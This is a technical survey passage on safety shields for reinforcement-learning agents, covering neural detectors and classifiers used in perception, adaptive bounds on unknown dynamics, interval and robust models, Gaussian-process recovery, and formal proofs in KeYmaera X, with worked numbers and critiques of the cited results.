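A shield that tracks possible states needs a specification of which readings each state can produce. Nobody can write one for a camera, because even a small image of 240 by 320 pixels has 76,800 pixels, whose values depend on the light, the weather and everything else in view. The usual remedy is a detector, a neural network that turns each image into the few variables that matter for safety. The shield uses only those variables to check the agent's action, while the agent still learns from the whole image. For the car behind, the detector would output the positions of the two cars. The agent could also use brake lights or road signs, although the shield's model contains neither.

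### A detector trained on pasted pictures

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. Training their detector requires one picture of each kind of object that matters for safety and one of the background. A program generates any number of training images by flipping and rotating the objects and pasting them onto the background at random positions. Because the program sets the positions, nobody has to label the images by hand.

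The detector divides an image into squares of 4 × 4 pixels. For each square and each kind of object, it estimates the probability that the centre of such an object lies there. If this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring square has a higher one, the detector adds an object to its list. The shield then applies its safety condition to every object on the list. Speeds and headings come from separate sensors.

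In one test task, the agent must collect crosses and avoid circles. The detector locates only the agent and the circles, because the crosses affect the reward but not safety. The agent learns to recognise the crosses from the image.

### Four assumptions and a safety theorem

The safety guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every object relevant to safety within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its true position.
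2. The run starts in a safe state, and every state that the agent reaches through safe actions offers another safe action.
3. The model of the motion includes every movement that can really occur.
4. The model of the controller includes everything that the agent's actions can really do.

The shield allows for the detector's error by adding a margin, as it would for any sensor with a bounded error. Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle, and the detector locates each of them to within $\varepsilon/2$. Their measured distance $d$ is then off by at most $\varepsilon$, and an acceleration $a$ is safe if

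$$d - \varepsilon > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right).$$

This is the condition for the car behind a stationary car, with $\varepsilon$ in place of the car's length. (As printed in the paper, the formula has the vehicle driving away from the obstacle. The distance here points the right way.)

At each step, the detector extracts the positions from the current image, and a monitor derived from a proof in dL uses them to test the agent's action. If the action fails, the program replaces it with a safe action chosen uniformly at random. The first theorem guarantees that every state of a run is safe, both during and after training, if the four assumptions hold along that run. The proof again uses an invariant.

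### What the shield does to learning

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent records the reward as if the action it proposed had earned it. Hunt and colleagues choose the replacement at random because, with a fixed substitute, the agent could not tell the unsafe action from the substitute and would have no reason to stop proposing it. A random substitute makes the outcome of an unsafe proposal more variable, and they expect the agent to avoid that variability. This fits the quadrotor results of Krasowski and colleagues, where recording the proposed action worked much better with random substitutes than with the closest safe ones.

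Suppose again that the agent's policy brakes with probability 10 percent, idles with 30 percent and accelerates with 60 percent, and that accelerating is unsafe. The shield divides the 60 percent equally between the other two actions, so the car brakes with probability 40 percent and idles with 60 percent. With a mask, it would brake with probability 25 percent and idle with 75 percent.

As with any fixed shield, the agent in effect learns in a new environment. In this one, an unsafe action has the average effect of the safe actions. A policy is safe if the monitor accepts all its actions. Every policy in the new environment corresponds to a safe policy in the original one (here, the policy with 40 and 60 percent) that earns the same expected reward, and the shield leaves safe policies unchanged. The best policy in the new environment therefore earns as much as the best safe policy in the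 original.

The second theorem goes further, stating that a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy without the shield also converges to the best safe policy with it. The proof does not quite establish this, because an algorithm that converges in the original environment need not converge in the shielded one. The conference version, by Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), drops the convergence claim and proves only that the best policies correspond.

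### Results in four simple tasks

Apart from the game with crosses and circles, the tasks were to follow another vehicle at a fixed distance, to reach a goal among obstacles, and to clear up a mess among obstacles. In the last task, hitting an obstacle removed it and created more mess to clear up, so an agent could earn extra reward by being unsafe. Hunt and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation with and without the shield, and the figures are medians of at least four training runs:

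| Task | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield | Final reward without shield | Final reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses and circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following a vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

For the first task, the 2021 version gives 14,108 unsafe actions without the shield. It gives rewards of 14.5 with the shield and 10 without it. The other figures are the same.

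The shield prevented every violation and barely reduced reward, although neither agent learned the last two tasks well. But the test was easy for the detector, because the images contained a few simple shapes of constant size and the detector had trained on pictures of the same shapes.

### Why nobody can prove the detector's accuracy

The 2020 version calls the four assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems. The 2021 version more accurately calls the first one strong. In it, Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no method for verifying that an object detector has bounded errors, and no convincing evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail.

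A proof that the detector is correct would have to cover every image the camera could take, so it would need a precise statement of where the objects are in each one. The equations of physics describe the car's motion precisely, but no formula links pixels to positions, which is why engineers train a network. In a simple game, a program could draw every possible screen and test the detector on all of them, but testing on a road can cover only a sample of the possible images.

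The third assumption also restricts the detector, because the theorem requires the model to fit the movement of the extracted positions rather than the true ones. A stationary robot might appear at 9.8 metres in one image and at 10.3 in the next. Both readings may be within the permitted error, but no model of a stationary robot fits a movement of half a metre. If a reading jumps towards an obstacle, the monitor may also reject every action. The proof therefore needs either noise in the model or the larger margins of Mitsch and Platzer, which keep the system safe for every true value near a reading.

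### Measuring how often a classifier is wrong

In another approach, the designer assumes that the network sometimes makes large mistakes and measures how often. The designer divides the state space into finitely many states, and a classifier assigns each image to one of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, for example, describes a taxiing aircraft using five ranges of distance from the centreline and three ranges of heading, which gives 15 states.

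In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the classifier outputs a set of possible states of the aircraft for each image, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The method uses labelled images to choose the size of these sets so that they contain the true state with a probability of, say, 95 percent. This probability is an average over the states in the labelled data. A shield changes which states the aircraft visits, and if it leads the aircraft into states that the classifier often confuses, the actual probability is lower. For this reason, the paper leaves a guarantee for the shielded aircraft to future work.

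Using past images requires a belief over states, and updating it with Bayes' rule seems to require the probability of each image in each state. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) avoids needing these probabilities by updating the belief with a classifier's estimate of the probability of each state given the image. Scarbro and Mangal instead treat the classifier's output as the observation, so they need only $Z(o \mid s)$, the probability that the classifier outputs $o$ when the true state is $s$. They estimate it from labelled images and build a shield in three steps.

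**Intervals for the error rates.** For each true state and each output, the program counts how often the classifier produced that output and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval that is valid for any number of samples. If the classifier classifies 100 images of a state and never mistakes it for a certain other state, the 95 percent interval for the probability of that mistake is still 0 to 3.6 percent.

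All the intervals must be correct at the same time. The aircraft model in these tests has 256 intervals, because it has 16 states (including one for failure) and 16 outputs. If each interval had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, these chances would add up to more than 100 percent, which would guarantee nothing. The designer therefore divides the permitted 5 percent among the 256 intervals, which raises the upper limit in the example to 8.8 percent.

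The result is an interval POMDP, a POMDP whose observation probabilities may lie anywhere in their intervals. The transition probabilities are still known exactly.

**A conservative set of beliefs.** When probabilities are known only as intervals, the same history of actions and observations is consistent with many beliefs. The exact set soon has too many corners to compute, so the program stores only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After each action and observation, it computes new bounds with linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Bayes' rule isn't linear here, because it multiplies uncertain numbers and divides by the sum of the products. The program therefore replaces each product with linear limits that contain all its possible values, then rescales the variables to remove the division. The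 stored set contains every possible belief, though it may also include impossible ones.

Suppose the system stays in one of two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier produces an output that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if all the uncertain values are as unfavourable as possible:

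$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54.$$

With the most favourable values it is $27/31 \approx 0.87$.

**A threshold for each action.** The shield starts from a safe-action policy $\sigma$ for exactly known states. It allows action $a$ if, for every belief $b$ in the stored set $\hat B$, the states in which $a$ is safe have a total probability of at least $\beta$:

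$$\min_{b \in \hat B} \sum_{s \,:\, a \in \sigma(s)} b(s) \ge \beta.$$

If an action is safe only in state 1 of the example, a shield with $\beta = 0.5$ allows it and one with $\beta = 0.6$ blocks it. Carr and colleagues' shield would block it in both cases because state 2 remains possible.

### What the interval shield guarantees

The guarantee contains two probabilities. Let $C$ be a set of safe states, and let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability with which an action in $\sigma$ keeps the system in $C$ for one step. Let $D$ be the labelled data, which the designer collects at random, and $\lambda$ the probability that all the intervals are correct. If the system starts in $C$ and the agent takes only allowed actions, then

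$$\Pr_D\Big[\Pr\big[\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}\big] \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \ge \lambda.$$

The outer probability accounts for an unlucky data sample, which can give wrong intervals. The guarantee then fails for the resulting shield, no matter how long it runs. The inner probability applies to a single run, where the action chosen at each step is safe with probability at least $\beta$ and then keeps the system in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. The bound over $H$ steps is the product of these factors across all the steps.

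The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. The tests used $\gamma = 1$, so with $\beta = 0.95$ the aircraft is guaranteed only a 36 percent chance of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that guarantee to 99 percent would require a $\beta$ of about 0.9995. Even with that threshold, a car that decides once per second is guaranteed only a 16 percent chance of staying in $C$ for an hour.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always has an allowed action. If the shield blocks every action, another procedure must take over, such as stopping the aircraft.

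### Results in four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on the taxiing aircraft, a pole balanced on a cart, and the Obstacle and Refuel grid worlds with altered observations. The controller was a deep Q-network trained without a shield, and a random allowed action replaced each blocked one. They compared their shield with the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues and with three others. One of the three used only the latest output, one tracked a single belief from estimated error rates, and one tracked 500 sampled beliefs from the intervals.

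The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck with no allowed action, or finished safely. Each entry comes from 200 runs, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. For shields with a threshold, the table shows the results for whichever of nine thresholds had the fewest failures.

| Shield | Aircraft | Obstacle | Pole on a cart | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
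| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Intervals, all beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow |

For the aircraft, the interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield and let far more runs continue than the shields without probabilities or memory. In Obstacle, it prevented about two thirds of the single-belief shield's failures, but most runs got stuck. For the pole, all the shields that could run did equally well.

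The interval shield's advantage over a single belief is smaller than it appears in the table. With thresholds chosen to maximize the number of safe runs, the single belief completed 63 percent of the aircraft runs and the interval shield 53 percent, but the single belief also failed more often (36 percent against 25.5 percent). In a further aircraft test with unfavourable error rates, the lowest failure rates were 29.5 percent for the single belief and 27 percent for the interval shield, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The single belief got stuck in 0.5 percent of those runs and the interval shield in 19.5 percent.

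The single belief is also much faster. On the aircraft, it took 9.4 microseconds per decision, while the sampled beliefs took 21 milliseconds and the interval shield took 83 milliseconds. The interval shield is still fast enough for a car that decides once per second, but its computing time grows so quickly with the number of states that it could not run on the pole's 82 states. Its main advantage is the proof, which neither of the faster belief-based shields has.

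Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using simulated camera data from the earlier paper. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. The interval shield failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. The conformal shield uses only the latest image, so it cannot use earlier ones to rule out states.

### The failures that each error model misses

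Hunt and colleagues bound the size of the detector's errors, which gives an absolute guarantee for a run of any length, as long as no error exceeds the bound. Scarbro and Mangal instead bound the probability of errors. Their guarantee allows for errors of any size but weakens with every step.

An undetected object is the most dangerous error that a bound on distance does not cover. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 metres, and the detector gives the front car a probability of 0.49. The car is then missing from the list, so the shield has nothing to check and allows the agent to accelerate at 5 m/s² for a second. Even if the front car holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 38.5 metres, and full braking from 25 m/s now requires 42.5. If the front car then brakes hard, they collide. A larger margin $\varepsilon$ would not have helped, because there was no reported position to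 add it to. The 2020 version assumes a known upper limit on the number of objects, but the shield would need an exact count to detect that one is missing.

An interval model can include this failure if "no car" is one of the classifier's outputs and the labelled images show how often it occurs when a car is present. The model still assumes that errors in successive images are independent once the states are known. If the classifier misses a car in 1 percent of images, the model gives three misses in a row a probability of one in a million. But the classifier may miss a truck in every image if the truck's colour blends into the sky, and a belief that combines several images then assigns a high probability to the road being empty.

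The interval model also depends on the labelled images being like those the system receives later. According to Scarbro and Mangal, the intervals remain valid if a new policy or a shield only changes which states the system visits, because the error rate in each state stays the same. This is the advantage over the conformal method, but it requires the error rate to be uniform within each state. With just three ranges for the pole's angle, a policy that keeps the pole near the edge of a range may produce a higher error rate than the one estimated from the labelled data.

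If the error rates change, because of fog or a new camera, say, the true rates can lie outside the intervals. The intervals measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of images, although Scarbro and Mangal present them as some protection against such changes. With 10,000 images instead of 100, the upper limit for a mistake that never occurred falls from 3.6 percent to 0.04 percent, but the classifier would still make as many mistakes in fog. A designer who expects fog has to collect labelled images in fog or guess how much to widen the intervals, because the existing data can't show how much is enough.

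## Shields for dynamics that are not fully known

The shield for the car behind uses the braking rate $b$ that the brakes guarantee. No sensor measures this rate directly, and it depends on the tyres, the load and the road. A cautious designer assumes a low value, 5 m/s² in the running example, and the car then keeps a larger gap than it may need. If data showed that the brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s², the thresholds at 20 m/s would fall from 20 to 13.3 metres for braking, from 40 to 33.3 metres for idling and from 65 to 54.6 metres for accelerating.

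A shield can use such data without a new safety proof if the original proof covers every value within certain bounds and treats the bounds as variables. While the system runs, a second program tightens the bounds, and the shield inserts the latest ones into its formula.

### A train with imprecise controls

Feng and colleagues call this an adaptive shield. In one of their examples, a train must stop by a point $e$, as in the earlier model with known constants. The controller now commands an acceleration $u$ between $-B$ and $A$, but the train's actual acceleration is

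$$a = \theta u + \varphi,$$

where $\theta > 0$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If the brakes and engine deliver only 90 percent of what the controller commands, $\theta$ is 0.9. A steady downhill slope makes $\varphi$ positive.

The shield works with a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\overline\theta$ on $\theta$, and an upper bound $\overline\varphi$ on $\varphi$. Full braking then slows the train at a rate of at least $b = \underline\theta B - \overline\varphi$. Let $\hat a$ be the highest acceleration that the command $u$ could produce, which is $\overline\theta u + \overline\varphi$ for $u \ge 0$ and $\underline\theta u + \overline\varphi$ for $u < 0$. The command is safe if

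$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat a T^2 + \frac{(v + \hat a T)^2}{2b} \le e.$$

(The paper uses $\overline\theta$ for braking commands too, which overestimates how hard the train brakes. If $\theta$ may be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and $\overline\varphi$ is 0.1, a command to brake at 0.5 m/s² may produce only 0.3, but the printed formula assumes 0.5.)

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, can command up to 1 m/s² of braking and decides once per second. The table shows how far ahead $e$ must be:

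| What the shield knows | Guaranteed braking | To stop at once | To command 0.5 m/s² of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ from 0.8 to 1.2, $\varphi$ at most 0.1 | 0.70 m/s² | 285.7 m | 326.4 m |
| $\theta$ from 0.95 to 1.05, $\varphi$ at most 0.02 | 0.93 m/s² | 215.1 m | 247.2 m |
| $\theta = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$ exactly | 1 m/s² | 200 m | 230.4 m |

### Why new knowledge may only enlarge the safe region

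The invariant for this train requires that $b$ is positive and that the train can stop in time by braking at rate $b$, so $x + v^2/2b \le e$. A proof shows that the invariant still holds after one round of control and motion if the bounds are correct. But the bounds can change between rounds, and the invariant must also hold after they change.

Feng and colleagues therefore require that tightening a bound never makes the invariant harder to satisfy. Otherwise, a new measurement could put the train outside the invariant, where the proof no longer guarantees a safe action. The requirement holds for the train because raising $\underline\theta$ or lowering $\overline\varphi$ increases $b$ and shortens the stopping distance.

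The shield keeps a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. This rule is correct only while the unknown values stay constant. If the rails become wet and $\theta$ drops below $\underline\theta$, the guarantee fails. A designer who expects such changes has to model the unknown as a function and assume a limit on how fast it can change.

### From noisy measurements to a bound

The train can sometimes measure its actual acceleration. Each measurement is $\omega = \theta u + \varphi - \eta$, where the error $\eta$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a known standard deviation $\sigma$. Two measurements under different commands are enough for an estimate of $\theta$, because $\varphi$ cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

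$$\theta = \frac{\omega_j - \omega_i}{u_j - u_i} + \frac{\eta_j - \eta_i}{u_j - u_i}.$$

The shield can calculate the first term. The second is unknown, but the distribution of the errors is known, so the shield can add a margin for them.

This margin is easiest to see for $\varphi$. If $\theta$ is known, each measurement gives an estimate of $\varphi$ with error $\eta$. Let $z_\varepsilon$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The average of $n$ independent estimates plus $\sigma z_\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ is then an upper bound on $\varphi$ that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the margin is 0.52 m/s² for one measurement and 0.052 m/s² for a hundred. Lowering $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold, to $10^{-9}$, increases the margin by only 15 percent.

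The designer sets a total error probability for the run, called the safety budget, and every new bound based on noisy data uses up part of it. When none is left, the bounds stop improving, but the shield can keep using the ones it has. Feng and colleagues prove that a run starting inside the invariant with correct bounds stays safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the whole budget. The guarantee holds for a run of any length, because only a wrong bound can cause a failure.

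A separate policy, which the agent can learn, decides when to combine measurements, how to weight them and how much of the budget to use. This policy may use where and when the measurements were made, but not their values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that make the train look safest. If each of 100 measurements independently gives a wrong bound with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 percent, and the tightest bound is the most likely to be wrong. For a similar reason, the shield must not reuse a measurement for a later decision. The train's later position may depend on the measured value, so even a choice based only on position could favour certain values.

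### A local bound that loosens as the train moves

In a second example, the track has an unknown, varying slope, which adds $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration at position $x$. The designer knows that $f$ never exceeds $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre of track.

A measurement at one place gives an upper bound on $f$ there, but the bound may be wrong a few metres further on. The shield therefore keeps a variable $y$ that is at least $f(x)$ throughout the motion. While the train moves, $y$ grows at the rate $kv$, the fastest that $f$ could grow. At each decision, the shield lowers $y$ if the latest data give a tighter bound.

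To find a safe stopping distance, the shield first uses the general limit $F$. With full braking at rate $B$, the train stops within $v^2/2(B-F)$ metres. Over that distance, $f$ can rise by at most $k$ times its length, so the train actually slows at a rate of at least

$$B - \min\left(F,\; y + k\,\frac{v^2}{2(B-F)}\right).$$

In one of the tests, $B$ was 4 m/s², $F$ was 3 m/s² and $k$ was 0.0025 m/s² per metre. At 30 m/s, the general limit alone gives a stopping distance of 450 metres. If the track is known not to slope downhill at the train's position, so that $y = 0$, the slope can add at most 1.125 m/s² within those 450 metres. The train then slows at 2.875 m/s² or more and stops within 157 metres. After 200 metres without new data, $y$ has grown to 0.5 and the stopping distance at the same speed is 189 metres.

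The shield can combine measurements from different places by giving each a weight $\lambda_i$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$f(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\omega_i + k|x - x_i|) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The shield minimizes the first sum by using only nearby measurements, and the second term by spreading the weight evenly over many. The best weighting depends on how quickly the slope changes and how noisy the sensor is.

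### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields in four tasks. In the first, a train climbed the same hill in every episode and had to stop just before a station. In the second, the track changed between episodes. In the third, a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night, using a lamp that lit only its surroundings. In the fourth, an aircraft had to avoid another that might not follow the rules for avoiding collisions.

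The table compares an unshielded agent, an agent with an adaptive shield and an agent whose shield never tightened its bounds. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Reward with fixed bounds | Crashes in training without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Changing track, irregular slope, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
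| Changing track, regular slope, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed during or after training. Tightening the bounds recovered much of the reward lost with fixed bounds. In the river task, the robot could not succeed without this tightening, because it had to learn where the bridge was to cross safely. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge.

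The train results may make the benefit look larger than it would be on a real railway. With the track dimensions printed in the paper, the slope changes the acceleration by less than 0.002 m/s², while the fixed shields allow for 2.5 or 3 m/s². (The printed values of $k$ do not match those dimensions, so there may be a mistake in the units.)

The learned policy for combining measurements adapted well to different conditions, earning 9.1 both on irregular track with a precise sensor and on regular track with a noisy sensor. A fixed rule that combined the available measurements at every step earned 9.6 in the first case and 6.4 in the second. A fixed rule that did so every 20 steps earned 8.5 in the first case and 8.7 in the second.

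The aircraft task shows how an error budget can apply to a yes-or-no question, in this case whether the other aircraft was following the rules. The budget was $10^{-7}$ per episode. Two independent checks each had a probability of $10^{-4}$ of wrongly reporting that the aircraft was following the rules, so one positive result was not enough. Two positive results had a joint error probability of $10^{-8}$, which was within the budget, so the agent could then make a gentler manoeuvre.

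Per-episode budgets add up over training. The aircraft trained for about 10,000 episodes, so the total probability of a violation could be as high as 0.001. With a larger budget of 0.1 per episode, the train on regular track crashed 124 times in training. The theorem's limit on the average number of crashes is at least 400 in that case, because there were at least 4,000 episodes.

The method also depends on how well the designer can bound the combined noise. In the hill task, the measurement errors were uniform instead of normal, so the shield needed a general inequality to bound their weighted sum. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of each error, gave the reward of 7.0 in the table. Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance, gave 5.4, no better than fixed bounds.

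### Learning transition probabilities from samples

In a finite model, a shield that allows a small risk requires the probability of every transition, which the designer may not know. In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn an interval for each probability from samples and build a shield that works for every combination of values within the intervals.

The samples come from a simulator. For every state and action, the program counts how often each next state occurs and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of that transition, as Scarbro and Mangal do for a classifier's error rates. These intervals define a robust Markov decision process, a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses transition probabilities within the intervals.

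The shield extends the earlier method in which the agent carries a risk budget $q$ and assigns a new budget $\alpha(s')$ to every possible next state. The budgets must now be affordable under the least favourable probabilities in the set $\mathcal P(s,a)$:

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

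Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from $s'$ against the adversary.

Suppose an action leads to a bad state with a true probability of 0.08, and the agent's risk limit is 0.1. If 8 of 100 samples end badly, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 0.152, so the shield blocks the action. If 80 of 1,000 samples end badly, the upper end of the interval is 0.099, so the shield allows it. A real model needs more samples because all its intervals must be correct at once.

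Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, since it may not have occurred yet. The designer must therefore either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for each one that exists. In the second case, the program can rule out further transitions once the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the bound for every model in the set, which includes the true model if all the intervals are correct. They also prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the agent can earn as much under the shield as with any policy that is safe for the whole set. The possible loss compared with the best safe policy for the true model shrinks as the intervals narrow. But for undiscounted rewards, the general estimate of this loss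 contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of states, so it helps little in deciding how many samples are enough.

The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. The program took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and used a 95 percent confidence level. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the required bound. When a shield existed, the agent met its safety requirement, and more samples brought its reward close to that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate.

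These tests could detect large differences in safety but not small ones. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm the 99 percent requirement in one of the grid worlds.

The method also needs a lot of data. The Pac-Man model had 4,624 states even without the coins, so taking 20,000 samples per state would require 92 million samples for each action. The samples must include dangerous actions, so they can safely come only from a simulator or existing records. The 95 percent confidence does not account for any difference between the simulator's probabilities and those in the real world.

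### Recovery with a learned model of the motion

The other two methods learn missing numbers or functions in a model that the designer has written. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the dynamics themselves, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance for each state and action. The variance is small near recorded data and large far from it, so the shield is more cautious in unfamiliar states.

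The designer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set in which this controller keeps the system safe despite disturbances and sensor noise. The agent may leave the set if it can get back. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then took over for the rest of $N$ steps. For each step $t$, it computes an ellipsoid of likely states,

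$$(x - \mu_t)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(x - \mu_t) \le z^2,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the predicted mean and $\Sigma_t$ describes the uncertainty. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

If each decision has an error probability of at most $\varepsilon_t$, the run stays safe with probability at least $1 - \sum_t \varepsilon_t$. With $\varepsilon_t = 10^{-4}$, this bound is 90 percent for a run of 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated (its errors stay within limits derived from its variance) and that the predicted states are nearly normally distributed. In the tests with obstacles, the predictions failed a statistical test of normality from the twelfth step onwards, although with 5,000 samples the test could detect even small deviations.

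A more serious problem is that the ellipsoids are too small. Goodall chooses $z$ so that a single normal variable exceeds it with probability $\varepsilon_t$, but an ellipsoid covers several variables at once. With four variables, as for a pole balanced on a cart, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99 percent of outcomes contains only about 99.2 percent. The stated bound therefore does not follow from the calculation. Larger ellipsoids would correct this but make the shield stricter.

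In all ten test tasks, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training. Some occurred earlier because the Gaussian process was not yet well calibrated. In the hardest task, which used a one-legged hopping robot, the backup controller acted at every step because the invariant set was too small for the shield to allow any of the learned policy's actions. The backup controller kept the robot upright, which earned 1,000 points.

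Calculating the ellipsoids is faster than simulating thousands of possible outcomes. For the pole, checking a 100-step recovery took 6.5 seconds with ellipsoids and 116 seconds with 5,000 simulations. But checking a 10-step recovery still took 1.1 seconds, which would be too slow for a car that decides once per second.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| | Feng and colleagues | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Goodall |
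|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Form of the equations, first bounds, distribution of the noise | Finite set of states; possible transitions or their minimum probability | Backup controller, its invariant set, size of the noise and disturbances |
| Learned | Tighter bounds on unknown constants and functions | Intervals for transition probabilities | The motion itself |
| When | While the agent acts | Before the agent acts | While the agent acts |
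| Guarantee | Safe for a run of any length with probability $1-\varepsilon$ | With a stated confidence, the risk stays below a chosen bound | Safe for a limited run with a stated probability, once the model is well calibrated |

None of these guarantees is absolute once the shield relies on noisy data. The adaptive shield comes closest. If its initial bounds are correct, it is absolutely safe until it uses part of its budget. The Gaussian process requires the least knowledge of the equations, but the designer still has to find a backup controller and prove that it works, which is difficult without a model of the motion.

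The adaptive shield suits the car behind best, because the equations are known except for a few constants. If braking is proportional to the command, gentle braking can be used to estimate how well full braking works. That assumption fails on ice as soon as the wheels slip.

The shield requires an upper bound on the front car's hardest braking, $B$, but watching the car brake at 6 m/s² shows only that it can brake at least that hard. No amount of observed ordinary driving would justify lowering the assumed bound of 8 m/s².

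## Proving that a shield is correct

Even if every bound in the model is right, a shield can still fail. Its safety formula may contain a mistake, its program may check something other than the formula, or the computer may round a number the wrong way. A complete safety argument has to establish four things:

- Every control that the envelope permits keeps the modelled system safe.
- The run-time check accepts only actions that the envelope permits.
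- The machine code computes the check correctly.
- The real system behaves like the model.

Proofs can establish everything on this list except the last item, that the model fits the world. A program can only test that while the system runs.

### Proving the envelope with KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. Prebet and colleagues illustrate its use with a car reduced to a single position $p$, which must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds:

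$$\text{ctrl} \equiv v := *;\; ?(p + Tv > 0) \qquad\quad \text{plant} \equiv t := 0;\; \{p' = v,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T\}$$

The invariant is $T > 0 \wedge p > 0$. To show that one round of control and motion preserves it, the prover replaces the programs with logic piece by piece. The controller's test becomes an assumption, and the differential equation becomes its solution, $p + vs$ after $s$ seconds. This leaves a statement about real numbers:

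$$T > 0 \wedge p > 0 \wedge p + Tv > 0 \wedge 0 \le s \le T \;\rightarrow\; p + vs > 0.$$

The statement is true because $p + vs$ always lies between $p$ and $p + Tv$, which are both positive. KeYmaera X checks such statements by quantifier elimination. This procedure can decide any statement built from sums, products and comparisons of real numbers, but it may take a very long time.

The model with two cars needs more work. Prebet and colleagues report these proofs:

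| What KeYmaera X proved | Time | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|
| The motion preserves the invariant, controlled car behind | 21.4 s | 15,378 |
| The motion preserves the invariant, controlled car ahead | 14.5 s | 17,456 |
| No collision, controlled car behind | 14.7 s | 21,068 |
| No collision, controlled car ahead | 16.4 s | 25,689 |
| The three-action controller refines the continuous one | 4.1 s | 2,446 |
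| The same refinement for the whole models | 2.9 s | 3,716 |
| No collision with the three-action controller | 1.2 s | 24,942 |
| The short run-time check is equivalent to the full one | 104.6 s | 11,902 |

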